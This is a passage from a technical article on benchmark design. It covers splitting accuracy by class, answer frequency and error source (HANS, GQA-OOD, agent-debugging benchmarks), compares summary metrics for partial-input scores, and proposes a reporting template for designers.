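| Mistral-7B | 0 | 53.5% | 82.0% | 67.8% |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B | 0 | 68.8% | 43.1% | 56.0% |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B | 3 | 99.8% | 2.8% | 51.3% |

Adding three solved examples to the prompt made LLaMA2-Chat-70B answer "entailment" on almost every HANS item. Its overall HANS accuracy fell by less than 5 points, and its accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI items went from 57.7% to 57.8%. Without examples, Mistral-7B favored "non-entailment", so the overlap cue, which pushes models toward "entailment", can't be the main cause of its errors.

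Average accuracy can also rise because a model starts to favor a different answer. Min and colleagues added a diagram-like representation of each sentence's meaning to GPT-4o's prompt. Accuracy rose from 82% to 87% on HANS but fell from 91% to 75% on MultiNLI. On both datasets, the model had become much more likely to say that the hypothesis didn't follow. Min and colleagues conclude that the representation exaggerated surface differences between sentences and didn't improve the model's reasoning about meaning.

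This makes HANS results hard to interpret without a class breakdown. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) strengthened the activity of some components of Gemma 3 1B that process grammar, and accuracy on HANS rose from 52.3% to 54.9%. The model may have become better at grammar, or it may just have predicted "entailment" less often. Reporting accuracy separately for each of the two classes would help distinguish these explanations.

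### Common and rare answers to the same question

Many visual questions have too many possible answers to list accuracy for each one in a table. Whether an answer is rare also depends on the context. Red is common for roses but unusual for violets, so a single list of rare answers would put many items in the wrong group.

Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues (2020) dealt with this by measuring answer frequency within each context in *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?* Their benchmark, GQA-OOD, reorganizes GQA, a dataset of automatically generated questions about real photographs. GQA already groups questions by what they ask and which objects they concern, so questions about the color of a rose form one group.

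They keep only groups whose answers are unbalanced, which they measure with normalized entropy:

ē = −Σ p_i log p_i / log d,

where p_i is the share of questions in the group with answer i and d is the number of different answers. The value is 1 if all answers are equally common and gets closer to 0 as one answer dominates. GQA-OOD keeps groups below 0.9. With two possible answers, this means that the common one accounts for more than about 68% of the questions.

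Within each group, an answer belongs to the tail if its count is at most 1.2 times the average count per answer in that group. The remaining answers form the head. Suppose a group has 100 questions about roses, and the answer is red for 70, white for 15, yellow for 10 and blue for 5. Its normalized entropy is 0.66, so the group stays. The average count is 25 and the cutoff is 30, so red is in the head and the other three colors are in the tail.

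By this definition, the tail contains about a third of GQA-OOD's validation questions, so it isn't especially rare. Lowering the multiplier makes the definition stricter. At 0.3, only blue would remain in the tail of the rose group.

To check that tail accuracy detects reliance on common answers, Kervadec and colleagues trained the same model separately on GQA's balanced training data and on samples of the same size from the unbalanced original.

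| Training data | Overall | Widest tail | Stricter tail | Strictest tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 60.7% | 45.4% | 33.8% | 24.6% |
| Unbalanced | 59.8% | 41.9% | 29.5% | 18.3% |
| Relative difference, from the paper | 1.4% | 7.7% | 12.9% | 25.7% |

The relative differences exaggerate the contrast. In percentage points, the gap grows from 0.9 overall to 6.3 on the strictest tail. Even so, most of the effect of the unbalanced training data was not visible in the average.

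A designer should report head and tail accuracy as well as the gap between them, because the gap can shrink when both accuracies fall. When Kervadec and colleagues applied a bias-reduction method to the same type of model, the gap shrank from 7.0 to 3.7 points, but head accuracy fell from 49.1% to 35.9% and tail accuracy from 42.1% to 32.2%. Of the methods they compared, this one scored highest on VQA-CP, a dataset on which reversing the training answers raises a model's score.

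Label errors can also be concentrated in tail groups, as they are in hard subsets. If 980 of 1,000 bananas are yellow and 20 are green, and annotators label 2% of the yellow ones green, about half of the bananas labeled green are actually yellow.

### When the best strategy fails on every rare item

Kervadec and colleagues count a model as biased when it wrongly gives a common answer to a question whose correct answer is rare. But a model that uses its knowledge well will also make this mistake if it can't get enough detail from the image.

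Suppose 90 of 100 bananas are yellow and 10 are green, and the photographs are so blurred that a banana's apparent color is right only 80% of the time. Eight of the green bananas look green, but so do 18 of the yellow ones. Only 8 of the 26 bananas that look green are green, or 31%, so "yellow" is still the better answer for a banana that looks green.

| View | Strategy | Yellow bananas | Green bananas | All bananas |
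|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 80% of the time | Always say "yellow" | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Right 80% of the time | Say what it looks like | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Right 95% of the time | Always say "yellow" | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Right 95% of the time | Say what it looks like | 95% | 95% | 95% |

With the clearer photographs, a banana that looks green is green 68% of the time, so the best strategy is to trust the view. In general, if p is the share of yellow bananas and r is how often the view is right, a green-looking banana is more likely to be green than yellow when

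(1 − p)r > p(1 − r),

which simplifies to r > p. The best strategy therefore switches abruptly when the view becomes more than 90% reliable.

So a model with 0% on green bananas may have the highest overall accuracy that the photographs allow. If the designer gives both colors equal weight, the ranking reverses, with 80% for the model that relies on the visible color and 50% for the one that always answers "yellow". The equal-weight average measures how the models would do if half of all bananas were green. If a model has no evidence that green bananas will be that common, a low score on this measure doesn't mean its answers were unreasonable.

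The same calculation suggests why models trained on MultiNLI predict "entailment" so often. If the overlap rule is right 89% of the time and a model's reading of the grammar is right only 80% of the time, the model does best by ignoring the grammar. BERT's 12% on HANS is still a failure of the model, because HANS tests the ability to read English sentences, and its sentences are clear to anyone who reads English, whereas a blurred photograph would limit a person too.

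### Varying the image quality

A designer could test whether weak evidence explains a poor tail score by showing the model the same bananas at several levels of blur. The designer also needs to know how reliable the view is at each level, for example by asking the model about the color of equally blurred objects that have no usual color, such as painted boxes.

- A model that ignores the image gets the green bananas wrong at every level, even when they are sharp.
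- A model that ignores what it knows about bananas gets about as many green bananas right as green boxes.
- A model that combines the two well gets almost no green bananas right in heavy blur, then improves quickly once the view is reliable enough.

The improvement would be more gradual in practice than in the calculation, because the same blur obscures some photographs more than others. If people do much better than the model at a given level of blur, the image contains evidence that the model misses. People's answers roughly fit this account. In the experiment with altered animals, they gave the usual number of legs far less often when they had longer to look.

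The model's probabilities would be more informative than its answers. In the blurred example, "yellow" is always the best answer, but a model that uses the picture should give green a probability of 31% when the banana looks green and 3% when it looks yellow. A model that ignores the picture would give 10% both times.

Kervadec and colleagues found similar evidence when they trained a model that received GQA's human-made annotations of the objects in each photograph instead of the pixels. Its accuracy was nearly the same on rare and common answers, while ordinary models' accuracy fell steeply as answers became rarer. Poor vision therefore probably explains much of the gap between common and rare answers. But this was a separately trained model with no intermediate levels of quality, so the result doesn't show that the ordinary models relied on common answers only as much as they should have.

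Models also give one answer more often when a text loses information. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026), a large model gave its most frequent answer to 38% of MultiNLI items, and to 65% after the nouns were deleted. MultiNLI's labels are almost balanced, so the model had no common label to default to. Deleting the nouns lowered accuracy by 28.2 points, or by 20.9 points after correcting for the model's preference. The preference may still have been partly sensible, since "neutral" is a reasonable answer when important words are missing.

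### Inserted errors and natural ones

Splitting a benchmark by how its items were produced is also useful, especially if it mixes natural cases with artificial ones. AFTraj, one of the agent-debugging benchmarks in Xu and Gao's audit, contains both. A method reads an AI agent's log one turn at a time and has to raise an alarm at the turn where the run goes wrong. The official test has 163 failed runs. The benchmark's creators inserted the error in 108 of them, and the agent failed by itself in the other 55.

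One method is a word-counting classifier whose only input is the current turn, so it can't compare that turn with anything earlier. A second classifier, called Probe, uses the internal activations of a small language model given the whole log so far. Both classifiers were trained on the creators' other runs, while GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had no training on the benchmark.

| Method | All 163 | Inserted errors | Natural errors |
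|---|---|---|---|
| Word-counting classifier | 50.3% | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.3% | 48.1% | 54.5% |
| Probe | 62.0% | 77.8% | 30.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60.7% | 63.9% | 54.5% |

The word-counting classifier and GPT-4.1 each found 82 errors, but only 36 of these were the same. The classifier found 19 more of the inserted errors than GPT-4.1 and 19 fewer of the natural ones, so the tie depends on how many of each kind the test contains.

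The classifiers' advantage on inserted errors doesn't by itself show that they learned traces of the insertion process, because inserted and natural errors also differ in subject. Every failure in a coding task was inserted, while most failures in agentic tasks were natural. Among the 68 agentic failures, the word-counting classifier's advantage shrinks from 45.7 to 12.5 points, and with so few runs the remaining difference could be chance.

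Xu and Gao therefore ran a separate test on 468 agentic failures. They compared a classifier that uses a turn's words with one that uses mainly the turn's role, position and length. The word-based classifier did better on inserted errors (64.2% against 44.6%) but not on natural ones (58.1% against 63.1%). This is better evidence that inserted errors have recognizable wording, although it doesn't show how much of the original gap comes from that wording.

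### A metric can hide a gap too

Aegis, another benchmark in the audit, asks which agents in a group conversation were at fault. Its scores include micro-F1, which pools all the accusations across conversations. If P is the share of accused agents who were at fault and R is the share of faulty agents whom the method accused, then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

GPT-4.1 had an F1 score of 50.0% (precision 56.0%, recall 45.1%). Xu and Gao compared it with a rule that blames every agent, which scored 49.2% (precision 37.8%, recall 70.2%). The rule missed some faulty agents only because their names in the answer key didn't match the list of speakers. The 0.8-point difference in F1 is within the margin of error.

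The gap is much wider, at 19.2 points, for the share of conversations in which a method named exactly the right agents. GPT-4.1 scored 20.7% and the rule 1.5%. However, exact matching gives no credit for naming two of three faulty agents. Reporting P and R separately would have avoided that drawback and still shown that most of the rule's accusations were false.

### Choosing and weighting the groups

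The best groups are those that test a suspected cue. If the suspected cue is word overlap, designers can split the examples by label, and if it is an object's typical color, they can split by how common the answer is. They should choose the groups before looking at results, because anyone who tries enough splits will find a large gap by chance. If two properties are correlated, as source and subject are in AFTraj, designers should compare results across one while holding the other fixed.

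Splitting accuracy by how much people agree on the label helps separate mistakes from unclear items. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) used inference items with 100 human labels each and found that models were more accurate where people agreed. They also read 40 MultiNLI items that the largest Llama 3.1 model got wrong, and all of them were open to interpretation to some degree.

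Some researchers summarize a breakdown by the accuracy of the worst group, which is risky when there are many small groups. If a model's true accuracy is 80% in each of 20 groups of 25 items, its worst group will typically score around 65% by chance.

Worst-group results also depend on the benchmark. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared these results for 22 training methods. The best method on Waterbirds, where a bird's background is a misleading cue to its type, was second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark. On a third benchmark, an ordinary model did about equally well on every group, so there was no real worst group to improve. Bell and colleagues recommend checking that ordinary training produces a gap between groups, that the benchmark distinguishes between methods, and that its results agree with those of similar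 benchmarks.

If the score should describe a particular population, the weights w_g should be the groups' shares in that population. A developer who wants to debug agents that fail by themselves should give AFTraj's inserted errors a weight of 0. DeepSeek V4 Pro then leads Probe by 23.6 points, even though Probe leads on the official mix. If w is the weight on inserted errors, Probe's lead in points is

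13.89w − 23.64(1 − w),

which is zero at w = 63.0%. The official share is 66.3%, just above that. The 95% interval for the crossing point runs from 38.1% to 92.0%, so the test can't really say which of the two is better on its own mix.

Reweighting has a cost in precision. For independent items, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(Σ w_g² a_g(1 − a_g) / n_g),

where n_g is the number of items in group g. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, it is about 7.5 points with the official weights and about 13 points if only the 55 natural failures count. A designer who knows in advance that a small group will carry most of the weight should collect more items for it.

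Reweighting also assumes that accuracy within each group would be the same in the target population. That is doubtful for HANS, whose template sentences about actors and lawyers don't much resemble ordinary text. For the bananas, the assumption holds only if the test photographs are about as clear as the ones users will take, because a model that uses its knowledge sensibly can go from 0% to 95% accuracy on green bananas when the pictures get sharper.

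## Reporting what the accuracy supports

To draw a conclusion about a model from these tests, many papers start by combining its scores with and without the image into a single number. The choice of formula can change the conclusion.

### Three summaries that disagree

Let A be a model's score with the full input and B its score without the part under test, both between 0 and 1. The simplest summary is the difference, A − B. Asadi and colleagues use the ratio B/A, which they call the mirage score, to express how much of its normal accuracy a model keeps without images. For PRISMM-Bench, the test about inconsistencies in scientific papers, Selch and colleagues use a reliance ratio,

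R = (A − B) / (1 − B),

which divides what the model gained from the input by the most it could have gained.

The table applies all three to LLaVA-Video-7B, the video model that Brown and colleagues fine-tuned on questions like VSI-Bench's.

| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Score with video | 36.7 | 57.1 |
| Score without video | 25.9 | 44.7 |
| Difference | 10.8 | 12.4 |
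| Ratio | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Reliance ratio | 0.15 | 0.22 |

The model came to depend more on the video if we measure by the difference or the reliance ratio, but less if we measure by the other ratio.

Fine-tuning raised the score with the video slightly more than the score without it (the blind score), so the difference between them grew. The model could get 92% of the gain without the video, compared with 71% of its original score, so the ratio of the blind score to the score with the video also rose. The reliance ratio rose mostly because the higher blind score left less room for improvement, 55.3 points instead of 74.1. It would have risen to 0.20 even if the video had still added 10.8 points.

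The change in the difference is also small. With 5,130 questions, each of the four scores has a margin of error of up to 1.4 points, so a rise of 1.6 points could be due to chance.

### What each summary assumes

Suppose a model can answer a share k of the questions without the image, and can read the answer from the image for a share v. If the two abilities are independent, the model fails only when both fail, so

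A = 1 − (1 − k)(1 − v) and B = k.

The difference is then v(1 − k), and the reliance ratio is exactly v. Here are two models that see equally well:

| | Model that knows more | Model that knows less |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable without the image (k) | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Readable from the image (v) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Score with the image | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Difference | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Ratio | 0.71 | 0.38 |
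| Reliance ratio | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Only the reliance ratio shows that they use visual input equally well. By this reasoning, fine-tuning did make LLaVA-Video better at using the video, which fits the widening of its gap on VSI-Bench-Debiased from 11.0 to 16.7 points.

Independence is a strong assumption, though, because some questions are probably easy both with and without the image. In the extreme case, where every question a model can answer from the image is one it can also answer without it, the reliance ratio is 0 however well the model interprets images.

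The reliance ratio can also stay almost the same when a benchmark changes a lot. When Selch and colleagues rewrote PRISMM-Bench's answer options in a rigid format, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score without the paper fell from 61.2% to 37.8% on the full set of questions. The difference between its scores with and without the paper grew from about 17 to 28 points, but its reliance ratio only rose from 0.44 to 0.45.

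Selch and colleagues adapted their formula from *Perceptual Score* (Gat, Schwartz and Schwing, 2021). Gat and colleagues divide the difference, A − B, by one minus the majority-class baseline to compare tasks, and by A to compare models on one task. They recommend using both. Dividing by A gives 1 − B/A, which is one minus the mirage score, except that Gat and colleagues replace each image with one from another test item instead of leaving it out.

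### Why a designer shouldn't subtract permitted knowledge

Subtracting the blind score treats every correct blind answer as illegitimate. In the table above, the model that knows more gets 70% of the questions right and the other gets 52%, but subtracting their blind scores reverses the ranking. If the benchmark is meant to measure diagnosis from a scan and a patient's history, the reversed ranking is wrong, because a good doctor uses both.

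Subtracting text-only accuracy also discounts correct answers that the model got from the image but could have gotten from the text. A model that uses the photograph to identify a banana as yellow has done the task, even if it would have guessed "yellow" without the image.

The safest choice is to report A and B side by side. If the construct permits some of the knowledge that contributes to B, the designer can read a sample of the correct blind answers and estimate how many depend on the permitted knowledge. For a pure test of vision, the reliance ratio is also useful, as long as the report includes both scores.

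### Details that change the numbers

*Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) corrects the ratio for random guessing by subtracting the chance level c from both scores:

(B − c) / (A − c).

For one small model, the ratios on two visual benchmarks, BLINK and MathVerse, were similar before the correction (0.83 and 0.85) but not after it (0.27 and 0.66). If we assume that VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions have four options and that its numerical questions have a chance level of zero, c is about 12 points. LLaVA-Video's ratio then goes from 0.56 to 0.72 instead of from 0.71 to 0.78.

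The method of removing the image can matter just as much. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), a model scored 92% on the benchmark MME with normal images, 54% with no image and over 80% with blacked-out images. The ratio of accuracy without the image to accuracy with it could therefore be about 0.6 or nearly 0.9, depending on the method.

Small samples make these summaries unreliable. Selch and colleagues report a reliance ratio of 69.0% for people and 53.5% for the best model, InternVL3.5 8B, on the questions from their user study. People answered at most 40 different questions with the relevant excerpt. The same model's ratio was 17.1% on all 384 questions.

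The difference between two scores also doesn't show how many answers changed in each direction. *From Reward Signal to Visual Utility* (2026) therefore splits it into the share of questions that a model gets right only with the correct image and the share that it gets right only with a replacement. Both shares are needed because guessing alone can raise either one. For example, *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) counts questions that a model gets right with the image and wrong with a black one. A model that guessed at random among four options both times would score about 19% on that measure, but it would also get about 19% of questions wrong with the image and right with the black one.

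Xu and Gao found a case where counting only the gains would have been misleading. On 168 logs from a video agent, GPT-4.1 was 7.1 percentage points less accurate than the simple rule of always blaming the final step. It found 27 of the 45 errors that the rule missed (60% of this hard subset), but it missed 39 that the rule found.

Designers should write out their formulas too, because metric names aren't standard. *From Reward Signal to Visual Utility* defines "image sensitivity" as how often the answer changes when the image does, while *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) defines it as how often the answer stays the same.

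### From evidence to claims

*The Computational Assessment Stack* (2026) names two established methods from educational testing for connecting evidence to claims: evidence-centered design and Kane's validity framework. Both require a warrant, a reason why the evidence supports the claim. The warrant for "this model can judge distances in a video" is that a model without that ability would have scored much lower. A high blind score undermines this warrant, even if the model can judge distances.

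The table lists common patterns of evidence and what they support.

| Evidence | What a designer may claim | What a designer may not claim |
|---|---|---|
| High blind score, little gain from training on the benchmark, answers change correctly with altered images | The model uses the image on the altered items, and many questions don't require it | That the full score measures vision, or that the blind answers come from general knowledge and not from leaked items |
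| High blind score, answers stay the same when a new image makes another answer correct | The model makes little use of the image on these questions | That it can't see, or that it relies on an artifact |
| Low blind score, large gain from training on the benchmark | A model trained on similar questions could do well without the image | That a particular model did so, or that the patterns are artifacts |
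| Low blind score and small gain, with several strong text models | These tests found few cues in the text | That the benchmark has no cues |
| Accuracy falls when a cue moves, but not after control edits | The model depends on the cue | That it lacks the intended ability altogether |
| High accuracy on ordinary items, low accuracy on clear exceptions to a true regularity | The model does well on typical cases and often misses exceptions | That it will often be wrong in ordinary use |
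| Two models tie overall but lead on different groups | Which model is better for a stated mix of cases | That they are equally good |

None of these patterns is enough to call a cue an artifact. For that, the designer needs evidence about the data, such as how Who&When Pro inserted errors into agent logs, or how often the pattern holds in another collection.

It is fair to report that fine-tuning raised LLaVA-Video's VSI-Bench score from 36.7 to 57.1, and that its score without video rose almost as much. The 20-point gain is therefore weak evidence of better spatial perception. Saying that the model ignores the video would be too strong, because it still scores 12.4 points higher with video than without.

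### How often benchmarks meet published checklists

Several groups have published checklists for benchmark designers. Bean and colleagues recommend including theirs as an appendix and explaining every skipped item. Of the 445 benchmarks they reviewed, 53.4% came with evidence that they measured what they were meant to, 32.4% included a comparison with people, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Their checklist covers memorization and error analysis but has no separate item for partial-input scores.

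Gevers and colleagues come closer because they ask designers for baselines that could reveal artifacts. They also ask anyone who reports a score to say whether the model was trained on the benchmark. They applied their 12 items for designers to three well-known benchmarks. SuperGLUE, a collection of language tasks, met six, and WinoGrande met five. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, met six of the ten that applied to it. All three met the item about baselines, so meeting it doesn't guarantee that a benchmark has few cues.

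In *BetterBench*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) scored 24 benchmarks on 46 criteria, including whether the developers state the score of random guessing and describe how people should and shouldn't interpret a score. For 14 of the 24, the developers neither ran the same model several times nor reported statistical significance or uncertainty.

A larger and more recent audit, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), covered about 100,000 results on 635 benchmarks and found that documentation is still poor. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation the audit looked for, and 96.5% of results lacked at least one setting needed to reproduce them. The audit gathered documentation automatically, so it may have missed some. In about half of the cases where several organizations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold.

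### A reporting template

*Evaluation Cards* notes that people have rarely adopted documentation that requires filling in long forms by hand, so a template should be short. The template below has seven entries and uses VSI-Bench as the example. The entries for the construct and the permitted knowledge are illustrations, since those are for the benchmark's designers to decide.

| Entry | What to report | Example |
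|---|---|---|
| Construct | The ability, the population of cases, and what the score does not cover | Judging counts, sizes and positions from videos of indoor scenes; not navigation by a robot |
| Permitted knowledge | What a competent reader may use, and what must not replace the input | Typical object sizes may help with scale but must not be enough to answer |
| Partial-input scores | Scores with and without each part, the baseline, the prompt, and the score after training on other folds | LLaVA-Video after fine-tuning: 57.1 with video, 44.7 without; baseline from answer frequencies: 34.0; text-only Qwen2-7B: 24.7 before training on other folds, 42.7 after |
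| Cue tests | Each edit, its control, and how many answers changed in each direction | Results of swapping in a video with a different correct answer, or "not run" |
| Breakdowns | Accuracy by class, answer frequency and source, with the number of items in each group | Counting questions with the answer "2" and with other answers |
| Filtering history | What the designer removed, by what rule, with which models, and what random removal does | VSI-Bench-Debiased: 2,768 of 5,130 questions removed by hand-written rules |
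| Date of audit | The date and the exact versions of the models | First posted in November 2025, with Qwen2-7B, a model from 2024 |

The construct entry is more useful if it also states how the benchmark assumes people will use the model, as *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) suggests. For instance, a medical benchmark might treat the model's answer as the final decision, while a hospital would have a doctor review it.

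For the partial-input entry, *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) offers four convenient conditions for multiple-choice questions: the full item, the image and options, the question and options, and the options alone. The options and answer format stay the same in all four, so a change in format can't explain a change in the score.

The audit needs a date because a newer model may find cues that an older one missed, as GPT-5.6 did in Ovcharov's exam items. Designers should therefore rerun the partial-input tests when much stronger models come out. They should also publish each model's answer to every question under every condition, so others can calculate whichever summary they need.
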